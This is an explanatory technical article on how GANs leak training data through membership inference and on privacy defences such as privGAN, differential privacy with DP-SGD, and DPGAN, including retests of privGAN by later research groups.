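# Privacy protection built into GANs: privGAN, RoCGAN, PATE-GAN and their limits

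## What a GAN is, how it leaks its training data, and what counts as protection

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns from a collection of examples and produces artificial ones that resemble them. Since GANs were introduced in 2014, researchers have used them to make images, audio, tables of data and synthetic medical records. A hospital that is not allowed to share its patients' files can, in principle, train a GAN on them and share the synthetic records instead. Much of the interest in GAN privacy comes from this use.

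Synthetic data is not necessarily anonymous, however, because a GAN can retain traces of individual training records. An outsider can sometimes work out from the model, or just from its output, that a particular person's record was in the training data. If every record came from patients with the same disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Several research groups have therefore tried to build protection into the GAN itself by changing one of its networks or the way it trains.

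### The two networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, built the model out of two neural networks. The generator, G, turns a vector of random numbers z, also called the latent code, into a synthetic sample G(z). The discriminator, D, takes in a sample and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the sample came from the training data and not from the generator. Training sets the two against each other over a single quantity, the value function:

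$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D gives real records high scores, and the second is high when D gives generated records low scores. Training adjusts D to raise V by labelling both kinds of record correctly, and adjusts G to lower V. Since G affects only the second term, it can lower V only by producing records that D scores as real.

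Training alternates between updating the discriminator, D, and updating the generator, G. To update D, the algorithm draws a batch of noise vectors and a batch of real records, and computes D's scores on the real and generated samples. To update G, it draws only noise, passes it through G and then D, and moves G's parameters in the direction that would have improved the scores. G therefore learns about the real records only through the gradients (the directions of change) that flow back from D, so privacy protection applied to D also covers G.

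Goodfellow and colleagues also derived the contest's theoretical optimum. For a fixed generator whose samples follow the distribution $p_g$, the best discriminator is $D^*(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. Substituting it into the value function gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical. The only optimum is therefore a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly, with a discriminator that outputs ½ everywhere.

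### Memorisation and membership inference

That result concerns the distribution behind the data, but a training set is only a finite sample from it. If the training set itself replaces $p_{\text{data}}$, the same algebra yields an ideal generator that reproduces the training records. Real networks rarely go that far, because they have limited capacity and training stops well short of the optimum, but they can go part of the way. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that optimising the discriminator to completion on a finite dataset would make it overfit, that is, fit the training examples better than fresh examples from the same source.

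A GAN can leak its training data by memorising it, which means retaining details of particular records and not just the patterns they share. The most obvious form is copying. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Models* (Padariya, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes work on tabular data in which synthetic tables often overlapped with the real training rows. More often, the model behaves slightly differently on records from its training set than on other records. A membership inference attack uses that difference to tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attack is white-box if the attacker has the model's internals and black-box if the attacker sees only its outputs.

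*LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first membership inference attacks on generative models, which try to identify the records a model was trained on. In the white-box version, the attacker has the discriminator, scores every suspect record with it and guesses that the n highest-scoring records are the training set, where n is the training set's size. This works because an overfitted discriminator gives higher scores to the records it trained on. The team trained GANs on a random tenth of each of two image collections, 13,233 photographs of faces (Labeled Faces in the Wild) and 60,000 small pictures of objects (CIFAR-10), so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The attack was 100% accurate on both collections against DCGAN, then a standard convolutional design. It was less accurate against BEGAN, another design, at 62% on the faces and 19% on CIFAR-10.

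Owners seldom release the discriminator, so Hayes and colleagues also tried a black-box attack, in which the attacker collects samples from the target, trains a separate GAN on them and uses that GAN's discriminator instead. Accuracy fell to 40% on the faces and 37% on CIFAR-10, still well above chance. On retinal scans from diabetic patients it was 22%, barely above the 20% expected by chance, but it rose to 81% when the attacker already knew 30% of the training records and 30% of the non-members. An attacker could plausibly have such knowledge of medical data.

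Hilprecht, Härterich and Bernau (2019), in *Monte Carlo and Reconstruction Membership Inference Attacks against Generative Models*, did without the second GAN. Their Monte Carlo attack draws a large number of samples $g_1, \ldots, g_n$ from the model and counts the share that land within a small distance r of the record x:

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,d(g_i, x) \le r\,]$$

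A record counts as a likely member of the training set if many generated samples lie within a radius r of it. The attack's success depends on both r and the distance measure. The version that worked best on handwritten digits compressed each image to its 40 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and set r to the median distance between a record and its nearest generated sample. An estimate that also gave weight to distant samples did no better than guessing.

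With a million samples from GANs trained on a tenth of the MNIST digits, the attack told a set of 100 training images from a set of 100 unseen ones about 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. It was much weaker on single images. Hilprecht and colleagues intended the set version for regulators, who may want to show that a company trained on a dataset it had no right to use. The same attack was right almost every time against variational autoencoders (VAEs), generative models that learn by compressing records and rebuilding them. The attack depends on good samples. On CIFAR-10, where the generated images were poor, the LOGAN white-box attack did better.

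Chen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *GAN-Leaks*, put these attacks into an order according to what the attacker holds.

| Level of access | What the attacker holds | When this happens | How the attack proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full black-box | Generated samples only | Someone publishes a synthetic dataset | Find the generated sample nearest to the record |
| Partial black-box | Samples and control of the latent code | A service lets users steer the output | Search for the latent code whose output comes closest to the record |
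| White-box generator | The generator's parameters | Researchers publish a trained generator | The same search, faster and more exact because gradients are available |
| Full model | Generator and discriminator | Developers publish the whole GAN for further training | Score the record with the discriminator |

At every access level without the discriminator, Chen and colleagues treated a small reconstruction error as a sign that a record was in the training data, because a generator should be able to reproduce a training record more closely than an unseen one. However, any generator can easily reproduce plain images, which causes false alarms. To correct for this, they trained a reference GAN on separate data and subtracted its error from the target's, which improved the attack in every setting they tried.

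On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, even the full black-box attack scored an AUROC above 0.95 when the GAN had trained on at most 512 images. AUROC measures how well an attack separates members of the training set from non-members; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack weakened as the training set grew. With access to the generator's parameters, it remained effective at 20,000 faces, but only up to about 8,000 records on a set of intensive-care patients. Leakage was also worse when the training set held all the photographs of each chosen person than when it held a random selection. Access to the discriminator was usually the most dangerous case, because the discriminator is trained to separate training records from other samples, so its output is already close to a membership score.

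All of these experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and concern GAN designs of that time, often with small training sets that encourage overfitting, so they show what can happen more than how often it does. Researchers have since developed attacks that work on many kinds of generator. *Generated Distributions Are All You Need for Membership Inference Attacks*, from 2024, criticises earlier attacks for neglecting diffusion models or attending only to them, and for requiring white-box access or shadow models (imitations of the target that the attacker trains), though the Monte Carlo attack needed neither. A defence that held against the attacks of 2019 may not hold against later ones.

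### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) approaches the problem from the other end. It asks nothing about particular attacks and instead limits how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two datasets adjacent if one contains a single record that the other lacks. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two adjacent datasets d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

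$$\Pr[M(d) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d') \in S] + \delta$$

The privacy budget is ε, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A second number, δ, is a small allowance for failure and should be below one divided by the number of records. At ε = 1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from δ. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

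The definition limits membership inference. Let S be the set of outputs that would lead an attacker to declare "this record was in the data". The rate of correct accusations can then be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the rate of false ones, plus δ. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly accuses 1% of outsiders can catch at most 2.7% of true members. If a record is equally likely to be a member or an outsider, no attacker can be right more than about 73% of the time. At ε = 10 that ceiling rises to 99.995%, so the definition guarantees almost no protection.

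The limit applies to records, not to facts about a population. If the data show that a symptom usually accompanies a disease, a private model may still reveal that link, and an observer may use it to draw conclusions about people who were never in the data. A person who contributed several records also gets less protection than the stated ε suggests. With δ = 0, the bound for k records is kε. This matters for collections of faces, where one person may appear in many photographs.

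Designers of private GANs rely heavily on the post-processing rule of DP, under which anything computed only from a DP output is also DP, with the same ε and δ. The rule holds because, for any function f of the output, f(M(d)) falls in a set S exactly when M(d) falls in the set of outputs that f sends to S, and the DP inequality already covers that set. If a GAN's discriminator trains under DP, the guarantee therefore also covers the generator, which learns about the data only through the discriminator, and every sample the generator produces.

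The usual way to train a neural network under DP is DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Abadi and colleagues gave it the following form. At each step the algorithm

1. draws a random group of records, including each with probability q;
2. computes the gradient for each record separately;
3. clips each gradient, shrinking it to length C if it is longer and leaving it alone otherwise;
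4. adds the clipped gradients together, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divides by the expected group size;
5. updates the model with the noisy average.

Clipping ensures that no single record, however unusual, can change the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) points out that once the gradient is private, applying it to the model is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss.

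Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget, so the total has to be tracked. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which gives a much tighter bound on that total than earlier methods. With q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or about 100 passes through the data, it gives ε ≈ 1.26. The best general-purpose theorem of the time gave 9.34 for the same training run. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the finished model's parameters and controls all the other records in the training set.

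According to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), the noise that DP-SGD adds often causes a marked loss of performance, results depend heavily on settings such as the clipping threshold and the batch size, and the method can amplify existing biases.

### A guarantee and a good test result

Empirical protection means resistance to the attacks that somebody has tried, and it can be useful. Hayes and colleagues trained a GAN on the faces of 500 people using dropout, which randomly switches off connections during training to reduce overfitting. The white-box attack's advantage over guessing fell from 52 to 23 percentage points. That result doesn't rule out a better attack that recovers the difference, or measure how much any one person's record still influences the GAN.

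A DP guarantee limits the success of every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, and the limit may be far above what known attacks achieve. Hayes and colleagues also tested a GAN with noise injected into its discriminator. At ε = 1.5 their attack did no better than chance, although that guarantee by itself would allow an attacker to guess membership correctly up to 82% of the time when members and non-members are equally likely. At ε = 28.3 the attack reached 85%. The images were very bad at every ε below 10, so no setting with a meaningful guarantee produced usable images.

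Chen and colleagues trained a face GAN with DP-SGD, using the largest amount of noise that still left good images. The resulting ε was above 10¹⁰, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Yet the attacks became consistently less successful, though they still did better than chance. Image quality barely suffered, but training took ten times as long. Clipping and a little noise therefore gave empirical protection against these particular attacks, but calling such a model "differentially private" without giving ε would be misleading.

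Claims of this sort are common enough that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published advice on judging them, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). When it announced the guidelines, NIST gave the example of a software vendor who promises that re-identifying anyone in a database will be impossible. DP guarantees only a bound on privacy loss, and the strength of the protection depends on the size of that bound. The proof also applies to the algorithm as designed, so a programming error can void the guarantee without any visible sign in the output.

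privGAN offers empirical protection by training several generators on separate parts of the data against a built-in attacker. PATE-GAN aims at differential privacy by training a discriminator on noisy votes. RoCGAN, which writers often list with these two, uses a second generator pathway to keep the output stable when the input is noisy. Its designers did not claim that it protects privacy.

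## privGAN: several generators on separate data, with a built-in attacker

privGAN trains an attacker alongside the GAN and penalises the generators whenever the attacker succeeds. Mukherjee, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *privGAN*, adapted the idea from classifiers. In 2018 Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr had trained a classifier together with an attack network, which tried to tell the classifier's training records from records it had never seen. A GAN version also needs some unseen records for comparison. privGAN gets them by splitting the training set, so that the records behind one generator are new to all the others.

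### The design

The method has four parts.

1. Pick a whole number N of at least 2 and divide the training set at random into N equal parts, with no record in more than one part.
2. Give each part i its own generator G_i and discriminator D_i. The discriminator D_i reads real records from part i only.
3. Add a privacy discriminator, D_p. It takes in a synthetic sample and outputs N probabilities, one for each generator that might have made it.
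4. Train D_p to name the right generator, and train each generator to fool both its own discriminator and D_p. A weight, λ, sets how much fooling D_p counts.

In symbols, where p_i is the distribution of the records in part i and $D_p^i$ is the probability that D_p gives to generator i, the value function is

$$V_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}[\log D_i(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D_i(G_i(z)))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log D_p^i(G_i(z))]\Big\}$$

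The discriminators and the privacy discriminator maximise this quantity, and the generators minimise it. Without the λ term, it is the plain GAN value function summed over N separate GANs. The λ term reaches its maximum, zero, when D_p always identifies the right generator with certainty. If D_p can do no better than assign equal probability to every generator, the term falls to −log N for each generator.

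Suppose one photograph in part 1 shows a man with an eyepatch and nobody in part 2 wears one. If G_1 produces eyepatches, D_p can use them to recognise its samples, which raises G_1's loss. Producing fewer eyepatches lowers it again. Features that occur in every part, such as two eyes above a nose, don't help D_p, so the generators aren't penalised for them. The penalty therefore applies to features peculiar to one part, which would include memorised details of single records.

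### What the loss function rewards

Mukherjee and colleagues worked out the best possible discriminators for any fixed set of generators. Writing $p_{g_i}$ for the distribution of generator i's samples, they are

$$D_i^*(x) = \frac{p_i(x)}{p_i(x)+p_{g_i}(x)}, \qquad D_p^{i*}(x) = \frac{p_{g_i}(x)}{p_{g_1}(x)+\dots+p_{g_N}(x)}$$

The formula for $D_i^*$ is the same as in a plain GAN, applied to one part of the data, and $D_p^{i*}$ is generator i's share of the total probability that the generators assign to x.

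Substituting these back in turns the value function into a statement about distances between distributions. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which for N distributions is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_1,\dots,p_N) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the N distributions. The JSD is zero when all of them are identical and reaches its maximum, log N, when no two of them overlap. Apart from the constant −N(log 4 + λ log N), the generators are minimising

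$$2\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{JSD}(p_i,\,p_{g_i}) \;+\; N\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{g_1},\dots,p_{g_N})$$

The sum on the left, the fit loss, measures how far each generator is from its own part of the data. The λ term, the disagreement loss, measures how far the generators are from one another. Mukherjee and colleagues also show that minimising the total amounts to minimising the fit loss under a cap on disagreement, and that the cap shrinks towards zero as λ grows.

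The main privGAN theorem is that the total loss reaches its minimum of zero if and only if every generator matches its part of the data and every part matches the true distribution. In that case privGAN and a plain GAN arrive at the same solution, so the protection does not reduce quality. The condition holds if each part contains infinitely many records, but Mukherjee and colleagues point out that membership inference would then reveal nothing anyway. With a finite training set the parts differ, and no choice of generators can bring both losses to zero.

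### A toy case

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each record takes one of three values, A, B or C, and let N = 2. Part 1 holds one A and one B, so its distribution is (½, ½, 0). Part 2 holds one B and one C, so its distribution is (0, ½, ½). The two B records belong to different people.

If each generator copies its own part of the data, the fit loss is zero. The average of the two outputs is (¼, ½, ¼), and the divergence of (½, ½, 0) from that average is ½ log 2 + ½ log 1, or about 0.35. The other output diverges by the same amount, so the JSD is also about 0.35 and the disagreement loss, 2λ times the JSD, is about 0.69λ.

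If both generators instead produce the pooled mix (¼, ½, ¼), the disagreement cost is zero. The fit cost uses the midpoint between part 1 and the pooled mix, which is (⅜, ½, ⅛). The divergence of part 1 from this midpoint is ½ log(4/3), about 0.144, and that of the pooled mix is ¼ log(2/3) + ¼ log 2, about 0.072. These add up to 0.216 for one generator and 0.43 for both. Pooling therefore gives a lower total than copying once λ exceeds 0.43/0.69, or about 0.62.

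Neither is the cheapest choice, however. At the break-even point, where copying and pooling both cost 0.43, a compromise in which one generator outputs (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the other its mirror image costs only 0.27. The best pair at λ = 1, the setting that Mukherjee and colleagues recommend starting from, is also a compromise:

| What the generators output | Fit cost | Disagreement cost | Total at λ = 1 |
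|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies its own part | 0 | 0.69λ | 0.69 |
| Both produce the pooled mix | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| (0.30, 0.59, 0.11) and its mirror image | 0.21 | 0.09λ | 0.30 |

The best pair of generators produces B 59% of the time, compared with 50% in the data, because B is the only value that both can produce without revealing to the attacker which one made it. A similar distortion appeared in the image experiments.

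All of these outputs consist entirely of training records, for a reason that applies beyond this example. Suppose we take any set of generators and replace every output that matches no training record with a randomly drawn training record. The parts of the training data stay the same, since they contain only training records. Applying the same random replacement to several distributions can never make them easier to tell apart, so neither loss increases. With networks of unlimited capacity, the generators can therefore always do at least as well by producing only training records, whatever the value of λ.

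Real photographs are almost all different from one another, and that case has an exact solution too. With N = 2 and no repeated records, each generator at the optimum devotes a share w of its output to its own part and 1 − w to the other part, where

$$\left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{\lambda} = \frac{1+w}{w}$$

The share is 99.9% at λ = 0.1, 71% at λ = 1 and 53% at λ = 10. If the owner publishes a dataset by drawing each image from a randomly chosen generator, as Mukherjee and colleagues suggest, the shares average out, and the published data would be an even resampling of the whole training set at every λ.

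The ideal discriminators would also leak. When each generator copies its part of the data, the formula for $D_i^*$ gives every record in part i a score of ½. When both generators produce the pooled mix, the score rises to ⅔, because those records are then less probable under the generator than under part i.

The loss function stops the generators from memorising different things, but it does not by itself stop a GAN from memorising its training set. Mukherjee and colleagues correctly describe the privacy discriminator as a regulariser that keeps each generator from memorising its own part of the data, but two generators that had both memorised the whole training set would satisfy it perfectly.

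Any protection must therefore come from the limits of real networks and from the way training proceeds. A likely mechanism is that G_2 gets no direct signal about the records in part 1, because D_2 isn't trained on them. If G_1 learns to reproduce the eyepatch, G_2 could learn to imitate it only through the weak, indirect signal from D_p, so it is much easier for G_1 to drop the eyepatch. Training would then tend to remove peculiar details, even though the ideal solution spreads them across the generators. If this explanation is right, the protection depends on network size, training length and dataset size, so anyone using privGAN on new data has to test for it.

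### Training order and warm-up

Mukherjee and colleagues copied the generator and discriminator of an ordinary GAN for each of the N pairs. The privacy discriminator has the same structure as the other discriminators, except that its last layer outputs N probabilities. The only new settings are therefore λ and N. N can't exceed the number of training records divided by the batch size, since each part of the data has to fill at least one batch.

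Training starts with a warm-up. For 50 epochs (passes through the data), the privacy discriminator trains on the real records and learns to say which part each one comes from. Its weights then stay frozen for the first 100 epochs of the main training. In the main training, each epoch runs as follows:

1. Each discriminator D_i trains on the real records of part i and on fresh samples from G_i.
2. The privacy discriminator trains on samples from all the generators, with the correct generator as the label. This step begins only after the first 100 epochs.
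3. The generators train against their own discriminators and against the privacy discriminator.

The generators' step differs slightly from the value function. The algorithm labels each sample with the number of another generator, picked at random, and rewards the generator that produced the sample when the privacy discriminator predicts this wrong label. With N = 2, the wrong label is always the other generator's number.

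The 100-epoch warm-up is meant to stabilize training. Without it, the combined loss swung widely at the start, possibly because the generators could not yet compete with the discriminator and the built-in attacker at once. The swings died down, and after 200 epochs the losses were similar for every warm-up tested.

The warm-up creates a privacy risk. During those 50 epochs the privacy discriminator trains on every real record, whereas each D_i trains only on its own part. Because the split is random, the parts differ only by chance, so the privacy discriminator can learn to tell their records apart only by picking up on those differences or by memorising which record went where.

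### Results against attacks

Mukherjee and colleagues tested privGAN on four image collections: MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, and a grey-scale version of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). They trained each model on a random tenth of the data for 500 epochs, which encourages overfitting, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared privGAN with a plain GAN that had the same networks as each privGAN pair.

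The privGAN paper used three attacks. One was the white-box attack of Hayes and colleagues, in which guessing would be right 10% of the time. Because privGAN has several discriminators, each record's score in this attack was the highest that any of them gave it. Another attack was the set version of the Monte Carlo attack by Hilprecht and colleagues, in which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

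The privGAN paper's "oracle" attack compares the distributions of discriminator scores for members and non-members and reports the total variation distance between them. This distance is the largest possible gap between the share of members that an attack using these scores correctly identifies and the share of non-members it mistakes for members. It ranges from 0, where the scores give no information about membership, to 1.

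| Attack | Dataset | Plain GAN | privGAN, λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box accuracy (chance 0.1) | CIFAR-10 | 0.723 | 0.568 | 0.424 | 0.154 |
| | LFW | 0.724 | 0.148 | 0.107 | 0.086 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.527 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.095 |
| | MNIST | 0.467 | 0.144 | 0.120 | 0.096 |
| Total variation distance (no leak: 0) | CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.244 |
| | LFW | 0.756 | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.261 |
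| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.674 | 0.323 | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| | MNIST | 0.438 | 0.310 | 0.235 | 0.048 |
| Monte Carlo accuracy (chance 0.5) | CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| | LFW | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| | Fashion-MNIST | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| | MNIST | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

privGAN leaked less than the plain GAN in every comparison, often by a wide margin. The gains against the white-box attack are the most striking. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy went from 0.723 to 0.424 at λ = 1 and to 0.154 at λ = 10. The Monte Carlo attack gave way more slowly. At λ = 0.1 it hardly noticed the defence on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it fell from 0.79 to 0.56 only at the highest setting. That matters because the Monte Carlo attack is the one that works on a published synthetic dataset, the most common way of sharing data from a GAN.

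Adding generators also made the white-box attack less accurate. With λ fixed at 1, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.424 with two pairs to 0.139 with four and 0.101 with eight, which is chance level. The Monte Carlo attack's results were less regular. On MNIST, its accuracy fell from 0.68 with two pairs to 0.53 with four, then rose to 0.60 with six.

On the face images, the total variation distance fell to 0.097 at λ = 1 and then rose to 0.261 at λ = 10. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that on some datasets, raising λ past its best value harms the quality or diversity of the samples, which in turn weakens privacy. Over the same range, the white-box attack kept getting worse, ending at 0.086, slightly below chance. Both results could hold if the scores of members and non-members still differed at λ = 10 but members no longer had the highest ones. An attack that looks only at the highest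 scores would miss this difference, so a white-box result at chance level is weaker evidence of privacy than it seems.

The oracle attack also has a flaw. Mukherjee and colleagues present the total variation distance as an upper limit for attacks based on discriminator scores, which is true for a plain GAN. For privGAN, they computed the distance separately for each discriminator, counting the whole training set as members each time, and reported the largest value. But each discriminator has trained on only 1/N of those members. If it scores the rest like any other unseen records, the distance can't go above about 1/N, even if it has memorised its own part perfectly. Part of the fall from the plain GAN's figures therefore comes from counting records the discriminator never saw as members.

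In the published results for CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.1, the white-box attack correctly identified 56.8% of the members. The attack labels exactly as many records as there are members, and there are nine outsiders for every member, so it wrongly labeled about 4.8% of the outsiders as members. The gap between these rates is 0.52, well above the supposed limit of 0.371. The limit fails because the white-box attack uses both discriminators, while the oracle uses only one at a time.

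An attacker could probably combine the discriminators more effectively. One way would be to adapt the reference GAN that Chen and colleagues used to strengthen their attacks. A complete privGAN release already includes such references, because each pair trained on different records from the same source. If D_1 scores a record much higher than D_2 does, that suggests the record was in D_1's training data. Mukherjee and colleagues used the highest score and also tried the average, with similar results, but did not report an attack based on the difference.

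### Image quality and the comparison with DPGAN

DPGAN, the main method compared with privGAN, trains the discriminator with DP-SGD. Mukherjee and colleagues ran it at ε = 25 and ε = 100, two of the lower values that still gave usable images. Those budgets are far too large to give a useful privacy guarantee, but DPGAN resisted the white-box attack at least as well as privGAN did at λ = 10. On CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy was 0.107 at ε = 100 and 0.098 at ε = 25, compared with 0.154 for privGAN.

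privGAN's advantage was the usefulness of its images. The team trained a separate privGAN for each class, generated as many synthetic images as there were real ones, trained a classifier on the synthetic images and tested it on real ones. Accuracy fell as λ increased, though on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the drop from a plain GAN was almost negligible at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1. At all three values of λ, the classifier was far more accurate than one trained on DPGAN's images at ε = 100.

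Mukherjee and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair to DPGAN, which gives up some usefulness for a guarantee that privGAN doesn't offer. They therefore also plotted classifier accuracy against white-box attack accuracy over many values of λ and ε. On both datasets they tried, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, privGAN had higher classifier accuracy than DPGAN at the same attack accuracy over most of the range.

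The paper's main figures for privacy and usefulness come from different models, which makes it less certain that privGAN loses little usefulness by protecting privacy. The attack results come from models trained for 500 epochs on a random tenth of the data, with all the classes mixed. The classifier results come from models that each trained on the images of a single class, for 200 epochs, or 400 on CIFAR-10.

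Image quality fell gradually as λ increased, and some classes became more common than they should be. On MNIST, the diversity of classes fell steadily with λ. This is expected from the toy case, since content that all the generators can produce is not penalized. Adding generators widened the range of classes in the samples, but a classifier was less sure which class each sample belonged to. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that a large N can ruin the results on a small dataset.

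All of these experiments use images. Microsoft's *privGAN* code repository presents the method as a protection for synthetic medical data, yet its notebooks cover only the same four image collections. Mukherjee and colleagues expect the design to extend easily to other kinds of data, but they did not test this.

### Retests by other groups

Three later groups retested privGAN, each in order to compare it with a defence of its own.

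Hassanzadeh and Tillman (2022), in *Generative Models with Information-Theoretic Protection Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how much of the protection comes from the privacy discriminator by setting λ to zero, which leaves two ordinary GANs on separate halves of the data. The white-box attack still did about 31% worse than on a single plain GAN, on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With λ = 0.01, the attack's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 18.3%, against roughly 49% for an unprotected model. Other settings reduced it to about 12%. Most of the improvement on that dataset therefore came from splitting the data, and the privacy discriminator added relatively little.

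Hassanzadeh and Tillman suggest that under-training is the explanation. Each pair sees only half the data and gets half as many updates per epoch, so it has fitted the data less when training stops. Mukherjee and colleagues had noticed signs of the same effect and remarked that sub-sampling alone may provide some privacy. If under-training is the reason, longer training could bring back some of the leakage. The original experiments are consistent with this. The white-box attack became more accurate with more epochs on both privGAN and the plain GAN, although it remained much less accurate on privGAN at every stage.

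privGAN's lead over DPGAN was also smaller in this retest. Hassanzadeh and Tillman tuned both methods to about the same white-box attack accuracy, then compared classifiers trained on each method's images. On Fashion-MNIST, the classifier trained on privGAN's images was right 79.6% of the time, compared with 76.1% for DPGAN's. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 37.6% and 34.6%, but results varied enough between runs to make the difference uncertain. DPGAN's CIFAR-10 images were closer to the real ones by Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality.

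Shateri, Messina and colleagues (2023), in *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack*, measured a much higher price. They used λ = 10 and N = 2:

| Dataset | Model | White-box attack accuracy (chance 10%) | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Plain GAN | 59.20% | 96.88% |
| | privGAN | 12.18% | 77.51% |
| | DPGAN | 10.07% | 59.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Plain GAN | 44.52% | 81.04% |
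| | privGAN | 12.96% | 67.07% |
| | DPGAN | 10.35% | 56.23% |

These results support the original paper's findings that privGAN can push the white-box attack nearly to chance and that it keeps more of the data's usefulness than DPGAN does. They don't support its claim that little utility is lost, because a drop of 19 points is large for a dataset as easy as MNIST. Shateri and colleagues tested only the strongest of the three original settings, and the loss would probably have been smaller at λ = 1. But at λ = 1 the white-box attack on CIFAR-10 was still right 42% of the time, so the small loss of utility and the near-complete protection come from different settings.

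privGAN also needs more computation than a plain GAN. In tests by Shateri and colleagues, privGAN had 9.49 million parameters and the plain GAN had 4.69 million. On Fashion-MNIST, Hassanzadeh and Tillman counted 5.11 million for privGAN and 2.24 million for the plain GAN. The number of parameters in privGAN grows almost in proportion to N.

privGAN has the most difficulty with very small training sets. Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2022) report in *Membership Privacy-preserving GAN* that, with 220 MNIST images, the discriminator-score attack on privGAN was more than 70% accurate after 200 epochs, where chance is 50%. They attribute this to the small share of the data that each discriminator sees.

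All three groups used attacks from 2019 to 2021, about the same period as privGAN itself. These were mainly the score-based, reconstruction and Monte Carlo attacks, along with the total variation distance and an attack on the discriminator's internal activations that Ha and colleagues borrowed from work on classifiers. None of the groups tested an attack designed for privGAN's structure or one of the newer attacks that work on many kinds of generator, so their results don't show how well privGAN resists either.

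### Separate owners

The parts of the split data could also belong to different organisations from the start. *Private data sharing between decentralized users through the privGAN architecture* (2020) gives the example of banks, where a successful attack would link clients to their bank, a connection that should stay private. The paper again tested privGAN with the white-box attack, using each record's highest score.

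That attack uses the maximum discriminator score to measure whether a record was in the training data at all. For a bank's client, the question is which part of the data the record was in. The natural way to answer it is to see which discriminator gives the highest score, but the attack discards this information, which is the most relevant here. Dividing the data by bank also breaks the assumption of a random split. Two banks may have quite different clients, and the privacy discriminator will then penalise each generator for reproducing real differences between them. The more the banks differ, the more useful information this will remove.

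### Limits and release advice

Mukherjee and colleagues state that privGAN offers no differential privacy (DP) guarantee. They hope that the cap on disagreement between the generators might eventually lead to one. That would take much more work, because disagreement is measured between generators trained on entirely different parts of the data and averaged over all their outputs, whereas a DP guarantee has to hold for every single record. Two generators may agree closely while both are strongly influenced by one unusual patient.

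Users also can't tell from the settings how strong the protection is, because λ and N, unlike ε, have no fixed meaning across datasets. In the original paper, the white-box attack at λ = 1 was near chance on faces but four times better than chance on CIFAR-10. privGAN also provides no way to calculate how much more a model leaks with each further epoch, whereas DP-SGD's accounting does.

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend a search instead of a calculation. A user should first tune an ordinary GAN, including its number of epochs, and then try values of λ and N, starting from λ = 1 and N = 2. If attacks do very well against the ordinary GAN, larger values will probably be needed. For each pair of values, the user measures how well attacks succeed and how useful the output is. Mukherjee and colleagues also point to a method by Liu and colleagues that estimates, with confidence intervals, how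 well the best possible attacker would do with a given kind of access. The estimate can serve as a certificate for one model and one dataset, but only for the kind of access it considered.

Their advice on what to release is as follows:

- Publish only synthetic data where possible, since this limits outsiders to black-box attacks.
- Draw each published sample from a randomly chosen generator. Samples from a single generator may be less diverse, especially when λ is low.
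- Never release the privacy discriminator. It can tell which generator made a sample, and an attacker could use that ability to infer membership.
- If the model itself has to be public, consider releasing one generator-discriminator pair, or a random selection, and keeping the rest.

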